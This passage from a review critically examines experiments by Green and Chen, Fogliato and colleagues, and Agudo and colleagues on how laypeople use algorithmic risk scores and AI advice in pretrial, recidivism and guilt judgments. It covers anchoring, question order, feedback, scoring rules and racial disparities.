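Telling people what each defendant had done, which was meant to train them, removed almost all the benefit of the score in the pretrial task. People who saw the score and received this feedback earned 0.751, compared with 0.774 for those who saw the score without feedback and 0.750 for those with no score.

The damage began right after the first case. In the feedback condition, 42.9% of people gave the same forecast as the tool for the first defendant, and an average of 26.4% did for the other 39. They also gave forecasts of 0% almost twice as often after the first case, and nearly three times as often in the loan task.

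Green and Chen suggest that the feedback led people to treat the task as a yes-or-no question. An outcome is always one or the other, so a forecast of 30% never looks exactly right afterwards. But the Brier reward penalises overconfidence. For a defendant whose true risk is 30%, a forecast of 0% earns the full reward seven times out of ten and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.70, while a forecast of 30% averages 0.79.

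People may also have lost faith in the tool after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe algorithm aversion, a well-documented tendency to abandon a tool for this reason. Both explanations fit the sudden drop in agreement with the score.

Feedback had helped in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, especially with violent crime, where people learned from it how rare new arrests were. Those experiments measured the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions, which does not change when a forecast moves from 30% to 0%, because both count as "no". The difference in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. People in Green and Chen's experiment may also have had less to learn from outcomes, because they already had a good idea of the usual level of risk from the scores.

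### Did people follow the better scores?

Green and Chen argue that people should rely more on a tool when it performs better. To test whether participants did this, Green and Chen compared each score's influence with the Brier reward it earned. In three of the five pretrial conditions that included a score (score shown, explanation and outcome feedback), participants relied less on scores that earned higher rewards. There was no significant relationship in the other two conditions, answer-first and pre-filled. The only result in the desired direction came from participants who received explanations in the loan task.

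Green and Chen conclude that people are unlikely to recognise and discount a tool's errors. They point out that the court in *State v. Loomis* assumed the opposite when it told judges to use discretion with each COMPAS score.

The test cannot support such a broad conclusion because the reward for a score depends on what the defendant did later. The table shows the reward for four possible scores.

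| Score | Reward if no violation | Reward if violation | Average if the score is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Suppose two defendants have identical profiles and scores of 30%, and only one of them later misses court. By this test, a participant should have relied more on the score for the defendant who appeared. But the participant saw the same information about both, so they would have had to predict outcomes better than the tool did. The profile was little help, since race and sex were the only facts in it that the tool had not used.

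Participants could have anticipated some of the variation in rewards. Low scores earn more on average than middling ones, so someone who trusted low scores more would tend to pass the test. But a score of 50% can be just as sound as a score of 10%, so its lower average reward would be a poor reason to trust it less. Giving low scores less weight than middling ones could produce the negative relationships that Green and Chen found. They did not report influence separately for each level of score, so it is unclear whether this happened.

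Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, criticise the wider practice of judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. If advice has a 70% chance of being right and a person's own answer has a 60% chance, following the advice is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses the answer with the better expected result. People can fall short of this ideal by following the advice too often or too rarely overall, or by following it in the wrong cases.

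The distinction can change how we interpret a result. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law school admission questions, they agreed with the original finding that people had followed the AI system too often. But this hurt participants' performance very little, and most of their losses came from following the advice on the wrong questions.

In Green and Chen's experiment, an ideal decision-maker would probably have stayed close to the score nearly always, because the profile added little. People who saw the score from the start earned 0.774, while copying it would have earned them 0.803. By this standard they relied on the tool too little, even though in many cases the outcome it predicted to be less likely occurred.

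Noti and Chen's reanalysis of the answer-first data has the same difficulty. In 36% of cases, the person's first answer was strictly closer to the outcome than the score was, and in about a third of those cases the final answer was worse than the first. They present this as a reason to withhold advice when people are better off alone. But someone who answered 0% for every defendant would have been closer than the tool in the 68% of cases where no violation occurred, and would still have had a much lower average reward (0.677). A closer answer in a particular case is therefore weak evidence that the person knew something the score didn't reflect.

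People may do better when they have other information and the score itself is faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The workers see a risk score from 1 to 20, along with the caller's account and the family's records. A technical fault had entered zeros for some of the facts used to calculate the scores. The researchers could calculate the correct scores, so they knew which of the original scores were wrong without waiting to see what happened to the children.

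The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score had misestimated the risk, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They may not have noticed the errors, since someone who relied mainly on the call would also disagree more often with a faulty score than with a correct one. Either way, the additional information gave them some protection against faulty scores, which Green and Chen's participants did not have.

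As in the previous experiment, participants rated the tool's accuracy at the end. In the answer-first condition of the pretrial task, they rated the tool lower when it had earned more on their 40 cases (p = 0.04). This test has the same weakness as the earlier one, and the result may be due to chance, because Green and Chen ran many such comparisons.

### Smaller racial differences

Green and Chen found racial differences in every condition with a score. The differences were smallest when people answered before seeing the score, and on both measures they were much smaller than when people saw the score from the start.

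| Difference between black and white defendants | Score shown | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of scores above the unaided estimate | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Average forecast relative to the score | 2.3 points | 0.6 points |

In the score-shown condition, scores higher than the unaided estimate had an influence of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Answering first appears to reduce that gap by about four-fifths. However, influence is measured from the person's own first answer in the answer-first condition, but from the no-score group's average in the score-shown condition.

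The choice of starting point can greatly change the measured influence. Suppose the no-score group's average for a defendant is 20% and the score is 40%. A person who would have guessed 0% sees the score and answers 20%, moving halfway towards it. The influence is 0 when measured from the group average but 0.5 when measured from the person's own estimate. Some of the racial gap in the score-shown condition could therefore come from differences in people's unaided estimates. In the answer-first condition, scores shown for earlier defendants may also have changed people's first answers, and the measure leaves out that influence.

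The size of the gap also varied between experiments. It was 0.14 in Green and Chen's previous study, which showed people the score from the start. A gap of 0.07 would be half as large.

The other measure is more comparable because it uses the difference between the final forecast and the score in both conditions. People who saw the score from the start went 2.3 percentage points further above it, on average, for black defendants than for white ones. In the answer-first condition, this gap was 0.6 points and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.053). Green and Chen report tests of whether each gap differed from zero, but not of whether the gaps differed from each other. The evidence favours a real reduction, though of less than two percentage points on a typical forecast.

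Outcome feedback had the opposite effect and produced the widest gap on this measure, 4.1 points. Forecasts averaged 1.3 points above the score for black defendants and 2.8 points below it for white defendants.

Noti and Chen's replication supports only some of these findings. In their answer-first condition, when the score was higher than a person's first answer, its influence was 0.35 for black defendants and 0.27 for white defendants, a gap close to the original one. But people's final forecasts were above the score on average for both races, and slightly further above it for white defendants. The replication had no score-first group, so it cannot show whether answering first narrowed either gap.

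### Genuine scores described as incorrect

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes the scores in Green and Chen's experiment as "sometimes incorrect", like those of COMPAS. This is true in the sense that the less likely outcome sometimes occurred. But the paper discusses the experiment alongside one in which an AI system gave people wrong information about which ingredient in a meal had the most carbohydrate, so a reader could easily conclude that Green and Chen had also planted errors and found that answering first helped people resist them.

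Green and Chen rounded the scores but did not otherwise alter them. They reported the effect of order for all forecasts together, with no separate figure for cases where the outcome went against the score. Such a figure would have been hard to interpret. People whose final answers are closer to the score generally earn more when the outcome goes the way the score suggested and less when it does not, so a comparison restricted to the misses would mostly show which group had stayed closer to the score.

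The answer-first group may well have been that group. Across the pretrial conditions, average rewards were higher where people matched the score more often (p = 0.012), and the answer-first condition had the highest average reward. If its participants did well because their answers ended up close to a sound score, the same behaviour would have made them less accurate with an altered score.

Learning from earlier scores could make this worse if a fault affected many cases. Suppose an error added 20 points to every defendant's score. People who answered before seeing the score could at first compare the inflated numbers with their own estimates, but after a few dozen cases they might have learned to estimate too high themselves, and the faulty scores would then seem right.

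## Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton: a second test of order

In a 2021 experiment, Fogliato and colleagues also randomly assigned laypeople to see a risk score either straight away or only after giving their own answer. The order made almost no difference to how often people were right. Those who answered first ended up closer to the score, which is the opposite of what anchoring predicts. The scores were genuine estimates from a statistical model, so the only known errors were predictions that didn't match the outcome.

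### Forty offenders from Pennsylvania

The cases came from the records of 117,464 people sentenced in Pennsylvania's criminal courts. Participants predicted whether each person had a new arrest within three years of leaving prison or starting supervision in the community. A judge at a bail hearing faces a different question, because these people had already been convicted, three years is much longer than the months before a trial, and missed court dates did not count. The rate of new arrests, 42%, was also higher than the 29.8% rate of pretrial violations in Green and Chen's data.

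The tool was a regression model that used age, sex, race, the current charge and criminal history. Fogliato and colleagues included race because versions without it overestimated the risk for white offenders relative to black offenders. The model had an AUC of 0.70. When the researchers treated an estimate of 50% or more as a prediction of a new arrest, the model was right about 66% of the time.

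The 531 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each read 40 short profiles. For each profile, they used a slider to estimate the likelihood of a new arrest from 0% to 100%, then answered yes or no to whether one had happened. In the first 14 cases, which were practice, they saw no risk score and learned the outcome after each answer.

In the next 25 cases, participants saw the scores and no longer received feedback. One group of 260 people saw the score together with the profile. The other 271 first answered both questions from the profile alone, then saw the score with a reminder of their answers and answered both again. Only their final answers counted towards their pay, but the researchers did not tell them this because they wanted people to take both rounds seriously.

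Participants had good reason to use the score. The instructions told them that 42% of the offenders were rearrested, and included a chart showing that the tool's percentages matched what had happened. Participants earned $1.50 plus a bonus of up to $5. The bonus depended on giving the correct yes-or-no answer in about half of the 25 cases, and on the Brier reward in the rest.

### Closer to the score but no more accurate

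The table compares the answers with the score for the 25 cases.

| | Score-first | Answer-first, before the score | Answer-first, after the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the score | 16.1 points | 18.8 points | 13.3 points |
| Yes-or-no answers that disagreed with the score | 34.6% | 38.3% | 34.6% |
| Yes-or-no answers that were right | 57.4% | 56.7% | 57.6% |

People who answered before seeing the score gave revised estimates that were closer to it than the estimates of people who saw it first. If seeing the score first had anchored people, the score-first group should have been closest. Their estimates were closer to the score than the other group's first answers, so it apparently had some influence on them. Random assignment makes it likely that both groups would have started from similar estimates, so the score closed about twice as much of the gap for people who had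 already answered.

This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues treated every estimate as independent, which exaggerates certainty. But even if the analysis counts each participant once, a difference of 2.8 points would fall within the usual margin of error only if participants' average distances had a standard deviation of at least about 16 points, which is larger than the overall average distance. A pilot with 50 people also found the same pattern, with average distances of about 9 points in the answer-first group and 12 in the score-first group.

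The yes-or-no answers were equally close to the score under both orders, and almost equally accurate. The data are consistent with a true difference in accuracy of about two percentage points either way. Neither group did well. Always answering "no" would have been right about 58% of the time, and copying the tool would have been right 66% of the time.

The percentages could have differed in quality even though the yes-or-no answers were similarly accurate. If the tool's estimates are sound and people's departures from them add no information, reducing the average departure from 16.1 points to 13.3 should raise the Brier reward by roughly 0.008 (0.161² − 0.133²), about the size of the gain that Green and Chen found. Fogliato and colleagues did not report Brier rewards for the two orders. They found no significant difference in AUC, but a small improvement could easily miss their strict threshold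 for significance (p < 0.001).

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and disputed the conclusion that order made no difference. Compared with their ideal decision-maker, the answer-first group lost less than the score-first group from following the tool too often or too rarely overall, but slightly more from following it in the wrong cases. Answering first may therefore have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them tell when to rely on the tool. But this method needs each person's unaided answer, which the score-first group never gave for these 25 cases, so the comparison depends on what was used in its place.

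### Why people who answered first moved further

Psychologists had reported a similar result six years before Fogliato and colleagues, who called theirs surprising. In the five studies in *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015), people who received advice before forming an opinion adjusted away from it. Their estimates ended up close to the advice less often than those of people who answered first and then revised. People who saw the advice first were also more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for other clues.

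In some of these studies, people guessed a stranger's age from a photograph, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*. In one, 605 people received sensible advice, the median guess of an earlier group, and those who saw it before guessing trusted it less. In another, with 1,232 people, some received very poor advice, such as that a man of 40 was 20 or 60. Those who saw the bad advice before guessing were drawn towards it and became less accurate, while those who had already guessed were less affected.

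The effect of order may therefore depend on how reasonable the advice is. Fogliato and colleagues showed people only sound estimates, so their finding that answering first brought people closer to the score may not hold for a badly altered score. The age-guessing results suggest that answering first could offer some protection against such a score. However, people can judge age fairly well from a face, and a short criminal profile gives them much less information for recognizing a wrong score.

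Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who saw the score from the start may have wanted to show that they were not just copying it, while those who had already given an answer had no need to. They also suggest that people who answered first noticed how similar the score was to their own estimate and came to trust the tool more. The evidence for this second explanation is weak, since 79.3% of the answer-first group said they trusted the tool, against 76.5% of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

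The procedure may have caused some of the movement. The second screen showed people their own number beside the tool's and repeated the questions, which encourages people to change their answers. It also makes it easy to average the two numbers, which someone who sees the score first can't do because they have no earlier number. Of the 271 people, 29 averaged the two every time, 17 always adopted the score, and 19 never changed their number.

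The changed yes-or-no answers also suggest that participants revised some answers because they were asked again, regardless of the advice. Participants changed "no" to "yes" 303 times, and in 47.5% of those cases the score was lower than their own first estimate, which is a poor reason to start predicting an arrest. Some may have had second thoughts or clicked differently the second time. The experiment had no group that answered twice without seeing a score, so it can't show how often this happens.

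For the last of the 40 cases, everyone saw the score immediately, and the two groups' answers did not differ substantially. If the answer-first group had come to trust the tool more, the earlier difference should have persisted. The evidence is weak because each person gave only one such answer, but it favours the procedure as the explanation for the earlier difference.

Even when they could see the score, participants ranked offenders less well than the tool did (an AUC of 0.62 against 0.70), so moving further towards the tool was not a mistake, whatever the cause. Collins (2025) argues in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that people more often stray too far from a good tool than stay too close to it, and these results fit that view.

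### Percentages and yes-or-no answers

Only about a third of participants kept to a 50% cutoff for their yes-or-no answers, although doing so would have earned them the most. The table shows how often people who had seen the score predicted a new arrest when their estimates were near that cutoff.

| Participant's own estimate | Share of answers that were "yes" |
|---|---|
| 40% to 49% | 44.1% |
| Exactly 50% | 76.4% |
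| 51% to 60% | 90.8% |

Participants leaned towards predicting an arrest, but most did not consistently apply a cutoff below 50% either. A participant might predict an arrest for one offender but not for another they had rated as riskier. Across the survey, participants' estimates averaged 50.4%, but they predicted a new arrest in 59.2% of cases. The tool's estimates averaged 42%, and only 29.5% of them counted as predictions of an arrest at the 50% cutoff.

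Whether a study asks for percentages or yes-or-no answers can change its findings. When Fogliato and colleagues converted participants' percentages to yes-or-no predictions at a 50% cutoff, the false positive rate was 40.8% and the false negative rate was 40.4%. When participants answered yes or no themselves, the rates were 49.2% and 32.0%. Accuracy barely differed (59.2% and 57.6%), so it would not have revealed the change in error rates. Lin and colleagues had used the same conversion, and their participants might have made more false positive errors if asked directly for a yes or no.

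Some of the mismatch probably came from carelessness, since it was more common in the fastest answers. The penalty was also small. Someone who estimated the risk at 45% but answered "yes" lost an average of two cents, and only if the yes-or-no answer was the one that counted toward pay for that case. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that some participants struggled with percentages, or felt that missing a future arrest was worse than raising a false alarm.

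A follow-up experiment gives little support to the idea that people weigh the two errors differently, at least when the difference is in money. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, used the same records, which date from 2004 to 2006. They paid one group 36 cents for each correct "yes" and 18 cents for each correct "no", reversed the amounts for another, and paid a third 27 cents for either. With p as the chance of a new arrest, a person in the first group earns more on average by answering "yes" when

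0.36 × p > 0.18 × (1 − p)

which means whenever p is above one-third. For the group with the reversed payments, the cutoff is two-thirds. Participants should therefore have answered "yes" much more often in the first group. Instead, all three groups predicted arrests in 57% to 59% of cases before seeing the tool's advice, although 90% of participants correctly recalled the payments. They may still have had their own views about which error was worse, and a few cents may have been too little to override them.

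Participants revised their percentages more readily than their yes-or-no answers, and they were especially reluctant to switch to "no". When a participant's first answer conflicted with the score, they switched 49.8% of the time if the score pointed to an arrest but only 14.8% of the time if it did not. One reason may be that someone who often says "yes" at 45% doesn't see a score of 45% as a "no". But participants were only slightly more willing to switch to "no" when the score was very low, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

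This reluctance is common in other settings. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined the answer-first group's yes-or-no answers with nine other datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with correct AI advice, they adopted it 34% of the time. When the advice was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. They were therefore somewhat better than chance at telling good advice from bad, but they changed their minds too rarely. In cases of disagreement, the AI was right about 62% of the time, while people's final answers were right only about half the time.

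Berger and colleagues propose keeping the two judgments separate and asking a second person, who has not seen the advice, to decide when they conflict. In their calculations, this was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It would require a second person for a large share of cases.

Guo and colleagues conclude that participants were better at giving percentages than yes-or-no answers, because they scored higher with percentages when both tasks used the same payoff scale. Much of that advantage may come from the scoring. Someone who knew only the overall arrest rate could answer 42% every time and earn an average Brier reward of about 0.76. With yes-or-no answers, that person could do no better than to say "no" every time and be right 58% of the time.

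### No sign of unequal responses by race

Green and Chen found that scores above people's unaided estimates had more influence when the defendant was black. Fogliato and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing the estimates people in the answer-first group made before and after seeing the score, and by comparing average estimates for the same offender with and without the score. Neither comparison showed a significant difference in influence by race.

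This result contradicts the earlier finding less than it might seem to. The influence gap of 0.14 in Green and Chen's first experiment would not have passed the stricter threshold that Fogliato and colleagues used. Fogliato and colleagues also did not publish the size of the gap in their own data, so a modest difference remains possible. The tools differed too. Fogliato and colleagues told participants that their tool used all the information in the profile, including race, so participants who thought race was relevant had less reason to adjust for it again.

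Participants' predictions still differed greatly by race. They predicted a new arrest for 70% of black offenders and 52% of white offenders, while the real rates in the full records were 51% and 37%. Among people who had no new arrest, participants wrongly predicted one for 61% of black offenders and 47% of white offenders. A score can influence predictions equally for both groups and still leave most of a gap like this.

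### Ten seconds a case

Half of all assessments took 10 seconds or less, and the average was 15 seconds. The answer-first group's second answers were quicker, at 9.4 seconds on average, because people had already read the profile. Without that group's answers to the 25 cases with scores, the median rises only to 12.2 seconds. Total time is a poor guide to effort, since many people seem to have taken breaks. In the score-first group, people spent an average of one-fifth of their time on just four of the 40 cases.

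Spending longer on a case did not make a correct answer noticeably more likely, although people who rushed through the whole survey tended to do badly. Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders again after removing answers given in under 3, 5 and 10 seconds, and still found no evidence of anchoring. Very quick answers are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but they make it harder to apply the findings to someone who has studied a case carefully.

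The researchers had already removed many inattentive people. Three of the profiles included a sentence stating the outcome, and anyone who then answered the yes-or-no question incorrectly had to stop. About 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey failed one of these checks. Someone answering at random would pass all three one time in eight, so if all 900 had been guessing, about 130 other guessers would have passed and made up roughly a quarter of the final sample. This estimate is rough, because many of those who failed were probably skimming rather than guessing. Random answers would tend to hide a real difference in accuracy between the two orders.

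Removing so many people could also have made the two groups less comparable. Two of the three checks came during the cases with scores, when the groups were already doing different tasks. If the longer answer-first procedure led to the removal of more careless participants, those who remained in that group might have paid closer attention to the score. Fogliato and colleagues do not report how many people failed the checks in each order.

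A software fault showed 188 participants all the cases where the tool's prediction came true before any of the cases where it did not. This is less of a concern for the comparison, because the fault affected similar numbers in the score-first group (89) and the answer-first group (99), so it is unlikely to have caused the difference between them. These participants trusted the tool about as much as others did, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which predictions had come true.

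### Predicting an arrest and choosing a sentence

The Pennsylvania records also show which offenders judges sent to jail or prison. The state's sentencing guidelines rate the seriousness of the current offence on one scale and the person's criminal record on another. Fogliato and colleagues estimated how each scale related to judges' decisions and to participants' predictions, holding the other scale constant.

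| One step up the scale | Change in odds that the judge imprisoned the person | Change in odds that participants predicted a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the offence | +63% | +5% |
| Criminal record | +46% | +43% |

Judges and participants responded similarly to a longer criminal record, but only judges gave much weight to the seriousness of the offence. In the drug cases described earlier, judges imprisoned people charged with felonies more than three times as often as those charged with misdemeanours. Participants predicted new arrests for 66% of the felony group and 59% of the misdemeanour group. A score that changed a judge's estimate of risk might therefore have little effect on a sentence that depended mainly on the offence.

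Risk should matter more at a bail hearing, where the purpose is not to punish. A score can also affect a case without changing a judge's estimate of risk. Fogliato and colleagues note that Pennsylvania's new sentencing tool helps determine when judges receive a fuller report on the offender, and that New Jersey uses its pretrial score when deciding whether to issue a summons or a warrant.

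## Agudo and colleagues: deliberately wrong AI assessments of guilt

Agudo and colleagues made some of the advice wrong on purpose, whereas the experiments on order described so far used genuine scores. In two experiments published in 2024, with 150 and 260 participants, laypeople read witness statements that pointed to a defendant's guilt or innocence, and a fictitious AI system contradicted the statements in a third of cases. The wrong advice made people's judgments less accurate. When people answered before seeing the advice, it could not affect their first answers, but their final answers, given with the advice visible, were not clearly better than those of people who had seen the advice first.

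Participants judged whether someone had committed a crime. They did not predict missed court dates or new arrests, so the results apply only indirectly to pretrial risk scores.

### Clear testimony and a fictitious AI system

The cases came from a bank of test materials with three invented crimes (a homicide, threats and a trespass) and 15 witness statements for each. An earlier group of people had rated how strongly each statement suggested guilt or innocence. Agudo and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it agreed with the statements, and the AI system's advice as wrong if it contradicted them.

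Agudo and colleagues had participants judge past guilt rather than future behaviour because they thought non-experts would find it easier. This also gave participants an unusually good chance of spotting an error, because witnesses can testify about a past crime but not about whether a defendant will miss court next month.

The first experiment had 150 participants from Spain, recruited through Prolific. Each judged three cases, and each case had seven statements that all pointed the same way, five clearly and two less clearly. The AI rated the probability of guilt as either "high" or "low". Its rating agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Participants did not know how often the system was right.

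For each case, the 76 people in the advice-first group (the equivalent of the score-first order) went through these steps:

1. They read the case and the statements.
2. They saw the AI assessment and chose to confirm or modify it. Anyone who chose to modify it then picked high, medium or low.
3. The assessment disappeared, and they gave their own judgment of high, medium or low "to close the case".

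The 74 people in the answer-first group gave their own judgment straight after reading the statements, then saw the AI assessment and confirmed or modified their answer. Both groups answered once with the assessment on screen and once without it, but in opposite orders.

### A better first answer

The table shows how many people gave accurate answers in the third case, where the advice was wrong.

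| When people answered | Advice-first | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the wrong advice | – | 66.2% |
| With the wrong advice on screen | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| After the wrong advice had disappeared | 36.8% | – |

Agudo and colleagues mainly compare the answers two groups gave without the AI assessment on screen, 66.2% and 36.8%. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). One group had not yet seen the wrong advice for that case and the other had, so the comparison shows how much the advice harmed people's judgment. It cannot show whether answering first leads to a better final decision.

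Testing whether answering first protects accuracy requires comparing the groups after both had seen the advice. At that point, 43.2% of the answer-first group and 34.2% of the advice-first group were accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.256). The plausible effect of answering first, calculated from the published counts, ranges from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 25. The results are therefore compatible with no protection, but with only 150 people judging one case each, the experiment could also have missed a large benefit.

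In the answer-first group, 49 people were accurate before they saw the advice and 32 were accurate afterwards. A few may have changed their minds simply because they had to answer again, but the advice is the most likely reason for a drop this large.

Removing the wrong assessment barely improved accuracy. In the advice-first group, 26 people were accurate with the assessment on screen and 28 after it was removed. They had answered the same question moments earlier, so some may have repeated their earlier answer.

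### The role of "medium"

Only 25 of the 150 participants (16.7%) accepted the wrong assessment, either by confirming it or by clicking "modify" and choosing the same answer. Agudo and colleagues conclude that participants did not comply excessively, but well under half of each group gave an accurate answer with the assessment on screen.

| Answer with the wrong advice on screen | Advice-first | Answer-first |
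|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI assessment | 15 (19.7%) | 10 (13.5%) |
| Medium | 35 (46.1%) | 32 (43.2%) |
| Same as the testimony | 26 (34.2%) | 32 (43.2%) |

In all, 67 people chose "medium", which matched neither the testimony nor the advice. Agudo and colleagues included this option partly to identify people who rejected the advice without being sure what to believe instead.

Some people would have chosen "medium" without the advice. Before seeing it, 25 people in the answer-first group gave an inaccurate answer, and the paper does not report how many of those answers were "medium". Even if all 25 were, the number of "medium" answers rose by at least seven after the group saw the wrong advice.

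A study that counted only how often people followed wrong advice would have missed most of this effect. The same could happen with a risk score. A judge who thinks a defendant is low risk but sees a high score might settle on moderate supervision. This would be recorded as the judge overriding the score, even though the score had led the judge to set stricter conditions.

Criminal courts are supposed to acquit when there is reasonable doubt, so a "medium" probability of guilt should lead to an acquittal. Of the moves to "medium", only those from "high" would therefore have changed the verdict. Agudo and colleagues did not report moves from "high" and from "low" separately for this experiment.

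### A second experiment with clearer evidence

The second experiment had 260 participants whose first language was Spanish, mostly from Mexico and Spain. They judged nine cases, three of which came with wrong advice. The advice on the first case was never wrong, so that people would begin with some confidence in the system. Agudo and colleagues used ChatGPT to help write six new cases, and 52 volunteers rated the new statements. The researchers dropped the weaker statements, leaving five clear ones per case. They reasoned that if people still followed the AI system's errors when the answer was obvious, that would be evidence of a serious problem.

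This time, people gave their own judgment on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100 (high probability). In the step that showed the AI assessment, the options were still only high, medium and low.

In the cases with wrong advice, when the testimony pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the advice gave an average rating of 18.1, and people who had seen it gave 28.2. When the testimony pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 for people who had not yet seen the advice and 70.8 for those who had. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.007 and p = 0.025). The wrong advice therefore moved ratings by 9 or 10 points, but the averages stayed on the side the testimony supported.

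The standard deviation around the average was about 15 points among people who had not seen the wrong advice and 21 to 23 among those who had. This suggests that the advice influenced some people strongly and others hardly at all.

Answering first again appeared to do little to improve the final answers. With the assessment on screen, 31.3% of the answer-first group were accurate in all three cases with wrong advice, compared with 29.5% of the advice-first group (p = 0.765). The difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 13, so a large benefit is less likely than the first experiment alone would suggest.

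These percentages look worse than those in the first experiment because a person had to be right three times instead of once. If the cases were independent, someone with a 67% chance of being right in each would be right in all three only about 30% of the time. Accuracy in a single case was therefore probably higher than in the first experiment, as one would expect with clearer testimony.

Agudo and colleagues write that the wrong advice in the second experiment again reduced the answer-first group's accuracy to the level of the other group. Only the first experiment measured this fall directly. In the second, people gave their first answers on a 100-point scale but chose their final answers from a list of three, so there is no comparable figure for how many were accurate before they saw the advice.

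Outright acceptance was again uncommon. Across both groups, 59 people (22.7%) accepted the wrong assessment in at least one of the three cases, and the order made no significant difference. Another 122 (46.9%) never accepted it but failed to match the testimony at least once, so they must have chosen "medium" when they did.

### When the advice was right

Correct advice improved accuracy in the first experiment. In the two cases where the AI assessment agreed with the testimony, 63.2% of the advice-first group judged both cases accurately after seeing the assessment, compared with 35.1% of the answer-first group before seeing it (p < 0.001).

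In their second experiment, Agudo and colleagues found no significant benefit from correct AI support when they analysed testimony of guilt and testimony of innocence separately. They conclude that correct support is less beneficial than it may seem, while incorrect support is critical because it increases human error. But in a test that combined both kinds of testimony, ratings were closer to the correct end of the scale after correct support (p = 0.022), though the effect was small.

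| Testimony | AI assessment | Average before advice | Average after advice | Share of the distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | High (wrong) | 18.1 | 28.2 | 12% |
| Guilt | Low (wrong) | 79.8 | 70.8 | 11% |
| Innocence | Low (right) | 18.9 | 16.9 | 11% |
| Guilt | High (right) | 77.8 | 81.3 | 16% |

The "before" figures come from the answer-first group and the "after" figures from the advice-first group. The last column treats "low" as 0 and "high" as 100, a simplification because the system gave no number. On that assumption, right and wrong advice had similar influence, and wrong advice moved people further because they started much further away from it. For example, someone at 19 is 19 points from a correct assessment of "low" but 81 points from a wrong assessment of "high".

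The same thing could happen with any advice that people give a fixed weight, if their own judgments are already mostly right. The harm from occasional large errors can then outweigh the gains from frequent agreement. In the second experiment, wrong advice narrowed the gap between the average ratings for guilty-looking and innocent-looking defendants by about 19 points, while right advice widened it by 5 to 6. On this measure, the advice would do more harm than good if it were wrong in more than about 22% of cases, and it was wrong in 33%.

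The first experiment suggests the opposite. If people's chances of being right in the two cases with correct advice were independent, the advice raised accuracy in each from about 59% to 79%. The combined gain of about 40 points slightly outweighs the 29-point loss in the third case. People were less certain of the answers in that experiment, so correct advice could help them more. Unaided predictions about defendants are even less accurate, so a sound risk score could help more than advice about an obvious case.

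Whether people should have ignored the wrong advice completely is also debatable. They did not know what information the AI system had. If it had only processed the same statements, its assessment added little. But if it had independent evidence and was right two times out of three, people should have given its assessment some weight. For someone 80% sure of guilt, the odds are 4 to 1, and a "low" assessment from such a system should halve them to 2 to 1, or 67%. Participants' average rating in that situation was 70.8, so they moved slightly less than this calculation would justify. Agudo and colleagues count any such movement as harm in their measure of accuracy.

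### What to do with the first answer

Agudo and colleagues say their results show that it is important for people to report a judgment before they receive AI support. The results support this only if someone uses that judgment. If the same person can revise it after seeing the AI's advice and only the revised answer counts, most of the benefit may disappear.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that a human should judge first, an AI system should then give a second opinion to catch possible human errors, and another person or a committee should settle any disagreement. Berger and colleagues, whose calculations appear in the previous section, propose much the same arrangement.

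In the first experiment, 49 of the 74 people in the answer-first group had given the opposite answer before they saw the wrong assessment. A reviewer comparing these initial answers with the assessment would have noticed a direct conflict in about two-thirds of cases. Comparing the final answers with the assessment would have revealed only 32 conflicts. Reviewers would also have to spend time on cases where the system was right and the person was wrong, and Agudo and colleagues do not report how many direct conflicts of that kind there were.

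Only 12 of the 150 people in the first experiment had worked or studied in the justice field. Agudo and colleagues defend their use of laypeople by citing Green and Chen's 2021 experiment as evidence that professionals behave the same way, but that experiment tested only laypeople.

### The contrast with RisCanvi

Agudo and colleagues modelled their confirm and modify buttons on RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It rates prisoners as low, medium or high risk for outcomes such as violent reoffending and failing to return from temporary leave. Staff use it when considering leave, parole and moves to less restrictive conditions. RisCanvi also covers people awaiting trial, but for them staff use only the ratings for self-harm and violence inside prison (Martínez Garay, 2025, *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*), so it does not inform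 decisions about pretrial release.

Agudo and colleagues cite a 2021 press report that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time. They contrast this with their own participants, who seldom accepted wrong advice. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* gives a similar figure from an official in the Catalan justice department, who said the tool's result matched the final rating in at least 95% of cases.

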